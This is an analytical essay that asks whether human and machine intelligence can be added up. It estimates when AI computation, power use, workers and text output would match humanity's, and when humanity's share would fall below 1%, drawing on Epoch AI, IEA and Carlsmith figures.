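It is unclear whether people and machines can even be ranked by intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, criticises the assumption that all intelligent beings fall roughly on one line from less to more intelligent. In Google's test of easy questions, for instance, people were strongest on vision, while AI models were strongest on mathematics and rule-following. Ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give vision relative to mathematics, and any figure for the human share would depend on that decision.

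### Five quantities that do add up

A forecaster can avoid these problems by counting something else. The five candidates below all have a unit and a true zero, but each can rise or fall without any change in what people or machines can do.

| Measure | What it leaves out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Watts | How much thinking each watt produces | If a model needs half the power for the same answers, it counts half as much |
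| Operations per second (FLOP/s) | How good the software is | A better algorithm that needs fewer operations counts as less intelligence |
| Equivalent human workers | Work that no number of people could do | The figure depends on the mix of tasks |
| Words produced | Thought without words, and whether the words are true or useful | A model that takes twice as many words to give the same answer counts double |
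| Economic value | Unpaid work and free knowledge | A service can count for less once AI makes it cheap |

Musk's phrase "petawatts of intelligence" suggests measuring intelligence in watts. Power is easy to add up, but a 2,000-watt kettle uses as much of it as about 100 human brains, so only the power used for thinking can count. The comparison then depends mostly on an estimate of how much thinking a brain and a chip each do per watt. Musk's earlier phrase "sentient compute", from his 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, is closer to operations per second. That measure accounts for differences in chip efficiency but not in software. It also requires a figure for the brain, which doesn't do arithmetic the way a chip does, so researchers have to estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate a brain.

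Counting equivalent workers comes closer to what most people mean by intelligence, because it starts from what a machine can do. But the number of workers an AI is worth can vary greatly with the method of averaging. An AI might translate as fast as 1,000 people but take ten times as long as one person to check the layout of a page. The average of 1,000 and 0.1 is about 500 workers. But if a job takes a person an hour, half of it translation and half layout, the AI would finish the translation in about two seconds and the layout in five hours, making it worth a fifth of a worker.

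Measuring by economic value solves the weighting problem because prices serve as the weights, but prices also reflect scarcity. If AI makes translation 1,000 times cheaper and people buy 100 times as much, spending on translation falls by 90% even though the amount of translation rises a hundredfold.

Neither measure handles joint work well. Suppose a lawyer with an AI drafts ten contracts a day. The lawyer alone would draft two, and the AI alone would draft none that a client would accept. Removing the AI would reduce output by eight contracts and removing the lawyer would reduce it by ten, so their separate contributions add up to 18, although the pair produces only ten. Any split of the ten between human and machine is a convention. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call such pairings "centaurs" and expect people to move in and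 out of them many times a day. If they are right, a growing share of the world's mental work will not be clearly attributable to either humans or machines.

### A score for one agent at a time

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply equally to a person, a fly or a program. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

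Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any task a computer could simulate, from guessing coin tosses to playing chess. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and no environment gives more than 1 in total. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The sum runs over all the environments.

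IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one environment and Deep Blue would fail at far simpler ones. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always makes the best choice given what it has observed, gets the highest possible score. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out K in every case. Legg and Hutter also don't know how a human would score, and suggest that the score might not be very high compared with those of some learning algorithms.

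The formula adds up a single agent's weighted rewards across environments, but it gives no way to combine the scores of different agents. The weights total at most 1, and so do the rewards in each environment, so no agent can score above 1. If an average person scored 0.2, six people would total 1.2, more than a perfect agent. A share would also need a score of zero to mean no intelligence, but an agent that acts at random scores above zero because some environments give rewards whatever it does.

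One way around this is to score humanity as a single agent that acts through its companies, universities and governments. But for the human share to fall below 1%, machines would have to score more than 99 times as much as humanity. If humanity scored above about 0.01, that would be impossible however good machines became, because 99 times 0.01 is already close to the maximum. The share claim would then be false. Legg and Hutter's measure is suited to comparing one machine with one person, but it can't support a claim about totals.

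### What groups of people show

If intelligence added up, a group's ability should follow from its members' abilities and their number. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues gave 192 small groups a range of tasks and found that groups that did well on one tended to do well on others. A single factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for 43–44% of the variation in performance. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that this factor correlated only weakly, at 0.15, with members' average intelligence. Squaring that correlation means that average intelligence accounted for about 2% of the differences in collective intelligence. Groups scored higher when members took equal turns speaking and were good at reading other people's emotions, although the emotion-reading test separates people poorly because many score near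 the top.

Woolley's team has replicated the result several times, but other researchers dispute it. *High-performing teams* reports that Bates and Gupta found members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. If so, collective intelligence mostly reflects the individual intelligence of a group's members. A later meta-analysis also questioned the collective factor, according to *Interaction among participants in a collective intelligence experiment*.

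The 2% and 80% figures are far apart, but neither supports adding up people's intelligence. Both concern the members' *average* intelligence, which stays the same if a group of three grows to six people of the same ability. The tests also compare groups with other groups, so their scores, like IQ, have no true zero. They can't show how many average people it takes to match one exceptional person, and the answer probably depends on the task. The studies also involved people, and *g versus c*, which pools research on collective intelligence, left out simulated groups.

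### Does a million copies count a million times?

An AI company can run many copies of one model, so whether minds can be added up matters more for AI than for people. Suppose an archive has 1,000 letters to translate, each taking an hour. Suppose a mathematician needs one idea to complete a proof, and a single copy has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

| Copies | Time to translate the letters | Chance of finding the idea, if copies think independently | Chance, if all copies think alike |
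|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 hours | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 100 hours | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 hour | Almost 100% | 0.1% |

On the letters, a thousand copies do a thousand times as much as one, but the next 999,000 add nothing because there are no letters left. On the proof, the value of extra copies depends on how differently they think. Real copies fall somewhere between the last two columns, because chance and different instructions lead them to try different things, but they share the same training and many blind spots.

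In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with teams of agents in 260 set-ups, giving each the same tools and computing budget. The effect of using a team depended on the task. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, the best teams did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning in a game, where each step depends on the last, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams also amplified errors, by about 17-fold when members worked separately and about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work.

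The teams in this experiment had to divide a fixed budget, so the result may understate what copies can do when each has its own chips. But more chips would not remove the main obstacle in planning, because the steps would still have to happen in order.

Statisticians have a formula for a related case, averaging the estimates of a group. If the errors of *n* members have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent members. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies of an AI are equivalent to about ten independent members, and so are a trillion. People share errors too, because they read the same books and trust the same experts. If the correlation among people were 0.01, all eight billion would be equivalent to about 100 independent members.

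The real correlations are unknown, but the choice of measure can greatly change the human share. A trillion copies of an average office worker would reduce it to 0.8% by headcount. With the correlations above, people would still account for 100 of the 110 independent estimates, or 91%.

Musk made a similar point when he argued that a curious AI would keep people around. He told Patel that intelligence needs "not just scale, but also scope", and that a few more identical robots would be less interesting than humanity. But if variety matters as much as quantity, measuring intelligence in petawatts is incomplete, because it captures only quantity.

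It isn't clear what should count as one copy. Evans and colleagues note that AI agents can now split in two, hand subtasks to the new agents and merge the results, so the number of agents can change by the minute. They also found that reasoning models improve by producing something like a debate among several points of view within a single chain of thought. Such a model could count as one mind or several. That is a good reason to measure work instead of counting minds, since the model translates the same number of letters either way.

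### Intelligence outside the head

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, raised a deeper objection in a 2017 essay. He argued that general intelligence does not exist, because a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary of this view, in which human intelligence is "largely externalized, contained not in our brain but in our civilization". Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, as part of an accounting system that was more intelligent as a whole than the scribe.

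Eight billion people with no writing, schools, laws or markets could do far less than we can, even though their brains would use the same power and perform the same number of operations. Measuring total human intelligence by adding up brains therefore misses much of what makes humanity capable, and nobody has proposed a unit for the rest.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and doubts that AI models belong in the sum at all. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, she compares them to writing, libraries and Wikipedia, which she calls "cultural technologies" that give people access to what others have created. On this view, counting a language model as an extra mind is like counting a library as an extra reader. Doing so would also count some human intelligence twice, once in the people who wrote the text and again in the model trained on it. The comparison fitted the chatbots of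 a few years ago better than it fits agents that write software and carry out other long tasks by themselves.

Gopnik also argues that there is no general intelligence, "artificial or natural", only several kinds that trade off against each other. According to the account of her talk in the Santa Fe Institute's *Transmission versus truth*, children are built to explore, adults to gather resources, and older people to care for others and pass on culture. If being better at one kind of intelligence means being worse at another, intelligence can't be measured on a single scale.

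Leading AI researchers also disagree about whether general intelligence is a meaningful idea. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's top AI scientist, called it "complete BS", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Musk wrote "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. But even if Hassabis is right, a system's intelligence can be general without being a quantity that can be added up.

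The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that lets its owner reshape the world. MIRI replied that humans would look like this to a chimpanzee, and that the world of 2017 would look like magic to people in 1517. The chimpanzee is the better example, because human brains changed very little between 1517 and 2017, so the second comparison supports Chollet's view that most of the gain came from culture.

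Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) offers another reply, that intelligence only has to exist in the fuzzy way most concepts do. A fuzzy concept is enough to say that people are more intelligent than chimpanzees, or that a machine is more intelligent than people, but it is too imprecise for percentages because it can't distinguish a share of 1% from one of 5%.

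None of these objections refutes the prediction that AI will outperform humans at most intellectual tasks, because that prediction doesn't depend on adding human and machine intelligence together. A chess program beats every human player whether or not general intelligence exists, and machines could do the same with contracts, diagnoses and proofs, one task after another. If human ability depends on culture, machines that learn to use that culture can benefit too, since they can use the same libraries and work in the same institutions as people.

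### Which versions of the claim have a meaning

Without a stated measure, "humans will have less than 1% of all intelligence" is neither true nor false. More specific versions can be tested. For example, human brains could use less than 1% of the power that goes into thinking, or perform less than 1% of the operations. People could write less than 1% of the world's new words, or earn less than 1% of the income from mental work. These could happen in different years, and some might never happen. A claim about equivalent workers can also be tested, once someone specifies the tasks and how much each one counts.

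The more extreme versions of Musk's prediction depend less on converting watts to intelligence correctly. If machines have 99 times the human total, doubling or halving the value of a watt in a chip moves the human share between 0.5% and 2%, which could put it above or below his threshold. If they have a million times the human total, a case he put to Patel in February 2026, even a thousandfold error leaves people with about 0.1%. But this holds only if the error is a constant factor. If each extra copy adds less than the one before, a million times the human total in watts could be worth very little more than a thousand times.

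Musk also uses his prediction about the human share of intelligence to argue that humans won't stay in charge. Watts are a poor measure for that argument, because a data centre that wastes half its power gains no influence from the wasted half. The number of people it would take to match machines at planning, persuading and building would be much better evidence, but is much harder to measure.

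## When would machines exceed the human total, and when would humans fall below 1%?

The date on which machines pass humanity depends on how far ahead people are now and how fast the machine total is growing. The formula for extrapolating a steady trend, with the human total as the target, gives the wait until the two totals are equal (parity):

time to parity = D × log₂(human total ÷ machine total)

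D is the time the machine total takes to double. The formula works for watts, operations per second, workers or words, but the dates differ because people's present lead is much larger on some of these measures than on others.

### Moravec's brain and Kurzweil's billions

Hans Moravec, the roboticist behind Moravec's paradox, worked out one half of the comparison. In the early 1970s he tried to make a mainframe computer see and found it far too slow for even basic vision. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

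Moravec then estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers understood it well enough to copy its work in software. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain gave him about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s. A good gaming graphics card now does, so his hardware forecast has held up well.

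The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the comparison to all of humanity in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumed ten billion people with brains that each perform about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, for a human total of 10²⁶. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the rest of his calculation. By the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new hardware would equal the human total. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and each year's new hardware would equal a billion times the human total. Kurzweil therefore chose 2045 as the date of the Singularity, his name for a profound and disruptive change in what humans can do.

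If machine intelligence were a billion times human intelligence, people would have about a ten-millionth of 1% of the total, far less than Musk's 1%. But Kurzweil's date for parity is almost the same as the one Musk gave two decades later.

AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil compared humanity with one year's production of hardware, when he should have used all the hardware in service. The mistake matters little if growth is fast, because when installed computing grows 3.3-fold in a year, 70% of it is less than a year old. More seriously, Kurzweil never explained why the transformation he predicted would require a billionfold lead, when machines would already have matched humanity in the early 2030s.

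### Watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the world's 8.3 billion brains use about 166 gigawatts. In the February interview with Musk, Patel put the world's AI computing at 20 to 25 gigawatts. Epoch AI's figures imply a similar total. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculated that the AI chips sold by then would draw over 10 gigawatts, and *AI Chip Sales* notes that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips.

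If AI uses 25 gigawatts, people have 87% of the combined total. To catch up within Musk's five years, AI's power use would have to grow 6.6-fold, or 46% a year. OpenAI's data-centre capacity, measured in watts, tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The later stages need far more power. For the human share to fall to 1%, machines would need 99 times 166 gigawatts, or about 16 terawatts, nearly five times the world's average electricity generation. In the more extreme version of Musk's prediction, machines would have a million times the human total and use 166 petawatts, close to all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

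Musk gave Patel some launch rates that allow a rough check on his timing. He expects rockets to carry a few hundred gigawatts of AI into space each year by about 2031, so a single year's launches would add more power than all human brains use. He thinks launches from Earth could reach about a terawatt a year before fuel supply becomes a problem. At that rate, reaching 16 terawatts would take 16 years. He also imagines a launcher on the Moon that sends up a petawatt a year, which would reach 16 terawatts in six days but would still need 166 years for the millionfold lead.

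All these figures depend on what counts as power used for thinking. A brain can't work without a body, and a whole human body uses about 100 watts. Counting whole bodies raises the human total to 830 gigawatts and delays parity by 2.3 doublings. Counting only the chips, and not the cooling and other equipment around them, halves the machine total and delays parity by one doubling.

### Operations per second

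*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the usual source for estimates of how many operations per second (FLOP/s) would match a human brain. The study, written for Open Philanthropy, drew on more than 30 experts and four methods. One method counts the signals that pass between nerve cells. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between those cells. Each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second, and imitating the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high figures give 10¹⁷.

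Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. The true requirement is therefore more likely to be below that figure than above it, although forecasters often treat 10¹⁵ as the central estimate of what a brain does.

Epoch AI measures the machine total in H100-equivalents. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and a chip twice as fast counts as two. The world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, an account of Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates one H100 at 1,979 trillion low-precision operations per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. On the central estimate, each H100 equals about two brains, so all the world's AI chips equalled about 40 million brains in March.

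Those 40 million brains' worth of chips used roughly 25 gigawatts, or about 600 watts per brain's worth. A human brain does the same amount of computing on 20 watts. Machines therefore look about thirty times larger relative to humans when measured by power use instead of operations, which makes parity arrive several years earlier.

The remaining input is the doubling time. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, the total's growth will eventually slow to match. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect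 a lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive.

A doubling time of nine months is probably the better guess. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year studied, doubling in just under nine months. A nine-month doubling also fits an older forecast, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which expected the world to have 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. Growth of 2.5-fold a year from the March 2026 total would give almost exactly that number, while growth of 3.3-fold would give about 160 million.

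The human total is 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s under the central brain estimate, and the machine total was 4 × 10²² FLOP/s in March 2026. The human total was therefore 208 times larger, so the machine total would have to double 7.7 times to match it. If it doubles every seven months, that takes four and a half years, until September 2030. If it doubles every nine months, it takes until January 2032.

With the low estimate of 10¹³, people were ahead by a factor of 2.1 in March, and the formula gives parity in November 2026 or January 2027. With the high estimate of 10¹⁷, people were ahead by a factor of about 21,000, and the formula gives parity in August 2034 or around the end of 2036.

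### From half the total to 1%

Successive doublings after parity cut the human share from 50% to 33%, 20%, 11%, 6%, 3% and 1.5%, and it drops below 1% during the seventh. Reaching 1% takes log₂(99), or about 6.6, doublings, which is 3.9 years at seven months each and 5 years at nine. On the central estimate, the human share would therefore fall below 1% between August 2034 and the end of 2036.

Changing the brain estimate by a factor of 100 also moves every date by 6.6 doublings, which is nearly equal to the gap between parity and a 1% human share. The date when humans fall to 1% under one of the three estimates is therefore about the date of parity under the next higher one. Two people could agree on how much computation the world's chips do in 2034 but disagree on whether the human share is 1% or half, only because they use different estimates for the brain.

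The world's AI computing capacity has probably roughly doubled since March 2026. If so, machines now account for about 1% of the combined total on the central estimate. The human share would take eight to ten years to fall from 99% to 1%.

Errors in the machine total matter much less. H100-equivalents are calculated from advertised speeds, and real chips are slower. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compared a model of chip performance with 111 test runs and found that Nvidia chips reached about 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated speed for moving data. If chips delivered only 30% of their advertised computing speed, parity would come 12 to 16 months later.

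Growth in raw operations may also understate growth in useful output. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that raw computing grew 2.6-fold. Agents have to keep a lot of text in memory as they work, so they also benefit from chips that move data faster, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

### Workers

A more direct approach is to estimate how many AI systems the world's chips could run at once. The newest Nvidia chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that these chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model. A token is the fragment of text, about three quarters of a word, that a language model reads or writes in one step.

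The range is wide because requests differ in length. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens, as in an ordinary chat. They could produce only 500 million a second if each contained 128,000, which is closer to what an AI agent reads during a long task.

Epoch AI assumed that each user expects at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing the total token capacity by 35 gives 571 million AIs working at once on short requests, or 14 million on long ones. The lower number, about 0.2% of the human population, is the better comparison with employees, because their work also depends on a lot of background information. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, so the number of AIs would match the number of people in early 2028 for short requests and in early 2031 for long ones.

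Two adjustments would bring those dates forward by nearly two years. The first is to include the other 60% of the world's computing, which multiplies the count by up to 2.5. The second is to account for working hours, since an AI can work all 168 hours of the week, while an employee might work 40. Together they raise the number of full-time equivalents about tenfold.

Adjusting for quality would instead lower the number of equivalent workers, but nobody knows by how much. The best models of November 2026 did not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees on any of its office tasks. If a firm needed ten AIs to get as much finished work as it gets from one employee, the two adjustments would cancel out. If no number of AIs could finish a job without a person, the number of equivalent workers for that job would be zero.

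### Words

Words are the easiest measure to check because companies publish how much text their models handle. Google said in May 2026 that it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 1.2 billion a second, as mithils3 notes in *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 5 billion tokens a second for all providers.

Most of these tokens are text that models read. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, as Epoch AI assumes for ordinary requests, they write about 560 million tokens a second. If the average person says 15,000 words a day, humanity speaks about 1.4 billion words a second, or 1.9 billion tokens. On these assumptions, people still produce 77% of the combined output.

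Humans may already have lost that lead. The number of tokens that models process has been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, machine output would exceed human speech by late 2026, and the human share would fall to 1% two years later. But the supply of chips to produce that text is growing only 3.4-fold a year. If output grew at that pace, machines would match humans in spring 2027, and the human share would fall to 1% in early 2031.

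Speech is a small part of what a brain handles. mithils3 estimates that representing everything one person sees would take 1.9 million tokens a second, so Google's whole fleet could process the sight of only about 650 people. By that count, humanity processes about three million times as many tokens as all AI providers combined, and AI would take 12 years to catch up even if its token processing grew 3.4-fold a year.

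### Do the results match Musk's five years?

Most of the table's ranges for operations come from doubling times of seven and nine months. The figures for watts are based on the assumption that chips do a third more computing per watt each year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025 according to Epoch AI, so AI's power use doubles every 9 to 13 months.

| Measure | Human total | Machine total, around early 2026 | Human share then | Parity | Human share below 1% |
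|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts | 166 gigawatts | About 25 gigawatts | 87% | 2028–29 | 2033–36 |
| FLOP/s, 10¹³ per brain | 8.3 × 10²² | 4 × 10²² | 67% | November 2026 – January 2027 | 2030–32 |
| FLOP/s, 10¹⁵ per brain | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 99.5% | 2030–32 | 2034–36 |
| FLOP/s, 10¹⁷ per brain | 8.3 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²² | 99.995% | 2034–36 | 2038–41 |
| AIs running at once | 8.3 billion people | 14–571 million | 94–99.8% | 2028–31 | 2031–34 |
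| Words written or spoken | 1.9 billion tokens a second | About 560 million tokens a second | 77% | 2026–27 | 2028–31 |

The forecasts Musk made in 2026 range from 2030 to 2032, which agrees with the September 2030 to January 2032 range calculated from the central brain estimate. That calculation assumes that a brain is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that every AI chip runs at its advertised speed, that the machine total keeps doubling every seven to nine months for about five more years, and that computation is a valid measure of intelligence.

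Musk didn't explain how he reached his date. He used petawatts, a unit of power, and by that measure AI would match the human total earlier, in 2028 or 2029, if its power use keeps growing as it has. His forecast would therefore allow for growth to slow considerably.

The match only modestly supports his forecast, because the brain estimates vary so widely. Switching from the lowest estimate to the highest moves parity by eight to ten years, while changing the doubling time from seven months to nine moves the central date by only 15 months. Any brain estimate near the middle gives a date in the early 2030s. Comparing Kurzweil's human total of 10²⁶ with today's machine total gives parity between late 2032 and the autumn of 2034, close to what he predicted in 2005. The billionfold lead he predicted would arrive later than he expected, in about 2050 at the earliest, because computing is growing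 more slowly than he assumed.

Musk has given no date for the 1% share, but he told The Economist in July that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, according to *Elon Musk on AI*. By then, in 2036, people would have about 1% of all computation on the central estimate. Machines would have a million times as much computation as people after 20 doublings from parity, between 2042 and the end of 2046.

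### Why equal computation need not mean equal ability

If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹³ FLOP/s, the low estimate, then machines' total computation has just passed humanity's or will within weeks. Yet people still do nearly all work, including most office work. Either the low estimate is wrong, or machines can have a great deal of computation without the matching ability.

The second explanation has better evidence. Dividing the computing power of the Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's calculation by the number of AIs they could run gives between 3 × 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each AI, which is within Carlsmith's range for a brain. An AI on a long task already uses about as much hardware as the central estimate for a person. It can write software and prove theorems that most people couldn't, but it can't be relied on to finish a week's work at Epoch AI.

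Software accounts for much of the difference. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008, but nobody could have made it hold a conversation. The same amount of computing now runs a capable AI agent because researchers have found better designs and training methods. AI Impacts quotes Kurzweil as writing that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and that understanding the software of intelligence is "even more critical". He expected brain research to supply that understanding in time, but most of it came from training large networks on text.

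Counting operations could also put parity too late, because better software might need fewer of them. If McCarthy was right that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough, human-level ability might need far less than 10¹³ FLOP/s, and machines could match humanity's abilities long before they match its computation. People also use much of their brains to see, hear and move. If only a tenth of a brain's computation goes into intellectual work, parity for that kind of work comes two to two and a half years sooner.

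Another reason Kurzweil expected machines to do more with the same computation was that they are more accurate and can always run at full capacity. AI Impacts replies that having some advantages doesn't mean machines have an overall advantage. People have advantages too, such as learning a job from a few months' experience.

The formula's smooth curves may therefore be a poor guide to how the human share of actual work would change. As long as AI can't do a task at all, more chips add nothing to its share of that task. If a new model could do it, the company could run that model on all the chips it already had. Suppose AI could first handle insurance disputes in 2032, when the world might have enough hardware to run billions of AIs at once. The human share of the capacity for that work could then fall from nearly 100% to a few per cent within months.

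## Is there enough power and hardware for that much machine intelligence?

Machines can pass the human total on schedule only if companies keep getting more chips, electricity and money. Under the central estimate of the brain's computing power, machines would match humanity's total computation between September 2030 and January 2032. Even if chips do a third more computing per watt each year, the hardware would need 1 to 1.4 terawatts, or roughly a quarter to more than a third of the world's likely electricity use in 2030.

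The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supplies, expects far less. Its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, will use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. The table combines that report's figures with Epoch AI's chip counts and the IEA's world electricity totals, as reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

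| Supply | Level | Growth | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| All electricity | 28,200 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 | 3.6% a year | 33,600 TWh in 2030 |
| Electricity for data centres | 485 TWh in 2025 | 17% in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 |
| Electricity for AI-focused data centres | Part of the 485 TWh | 50% in 2025 | Three times the 2025 level in 2030 |
| AI chips | About 20 million H100-equivalents in spring 2026 | 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year | Memory shortage until at least the end of 2027 |
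| Largest technology companies' capital spending | Over $400 billion in 2025 | 75% expected in 2026 | About $700 billion in 2026 |

### Electricity and the grid

The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of about 108 gigawatts. Human brains together use about 166 gigawatts, so on that projection data centres would still use less power than brains, even if they ran nothing but AI.

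Tripling in five years means growing about 25% a year. At that rate, AI's power use would rise from 25 gigawatts in early 2026 to match that of human brains in about 2034, several years later than OpenAI's recent growth would suggest. If the 50% growth of 2025 continued, it would reach that level in late 2030. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index estimates AI's power use at 29.6 gigawatts, but starting from that figure brings the 2034 date forward by less than a year.

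The IEA expects slower growth because equipment is scarce. Its slides, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), show bottlenecks such as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines on a timeline that runs to six years. Some American developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas plants on site, but to keep the supply reliable they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. Musk told Patel that turbine makers were sold out through 2030, and that only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes.

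In November the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* warned that investment in data centres was pushing grids towards their limits. Fewer than 100 projects could draw as much power as Britain does at its peak, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026).

Musk also said that electricity output outside China was nearly flat. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that world demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, though those figures include China. The world is on course to add about 1,100 TWh a year, equivalent to a constant 126 gigawatts. If AI got all of it, less than a year and a half of growth could power chips that use as much electricity as all human brains use energy. But factories, vehicles and air conditioners need most of that electricity, and much of it will be far from where companies want to build data centers.

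### Chips and memory

On the central estimate, matching humanity's computation would take about 4 billion H100-equivalents, roughly 200 times as many as existed in the spring. Companies would need fewer than 200 times as many physical chips, because each new model does more computation. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that Nvidia already earns most of its AI revenue from the newer B300 and less than a tenth from the H100.

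High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, is in the shortest supply. The IEA says the shortage developed over about six months and should last through at least the end of 2027. Musk also named memory as his biggest concern. He told Patel that he had secured all the production he could from the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung, and that a new factory takes five years to reach high output with few defects. A factory started in early 2027 would reach that point in early 2032, at the end of the period in which Musk expects AI to pass the human total. Most of the chips for his forecast would therefore have to come from factories that companies have already started.

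Musk plans to build a much larger chip factory, which he calls a TeraFab. He said "I don't know how to build a fab yet" but added that he would work it out.

### Money

Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Meta alone planned to spend $115–135 billion in 2026, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $62.3 billion in a single quarter, 75% more than a year earlier, according to Phillips.

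OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project should provide more than 9 gigawatts by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which implies a rough price of $55 billion per gigawatt. Only 0.3 gigawatts were running in April 2026. At Stargate's price, expanding AI from 25 to 166 gigawatts would cost about $8 trillion. That is 11 years of the big companies' spending at the 2026 level, or four years if spending keeps growing 75% a year and all of it goes to AI. Reaching the 16 terawatts at which people would have 1% of the watts would cost about $900 trillion, more than seven times the world's yearly output.

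The IEA says these investments have already outgrown what companies can fund on their own, so their pace will depend on whether investors expect good returns. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can grow for a few more years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, scaling would require "an economic transformation", because AI would have to earn a large part of the world's income before anyone could afford to build on that scale. Erdil expects growth to slow for the same reason.

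### How far efficiency replaces power plants

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Chips do only about a third more computing per watt each year, so most of that gain must come from software. If people replaced every ordinary internet search with a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use today.

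AI-focused data centres still used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, because people gave AI more tasks and harder ones. Making a video, reasoning through a problem or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Greater efficiency has so far let companies do more with each power plant without reducing the number they want. After a year, with 1.5 times the electricity and a tenth of the energy per task, AI could do 15 times as many tasks of the same kind.

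People's share of finished work could therefore fall sharply while their share of the power hardly changed.

### Votes against data centres

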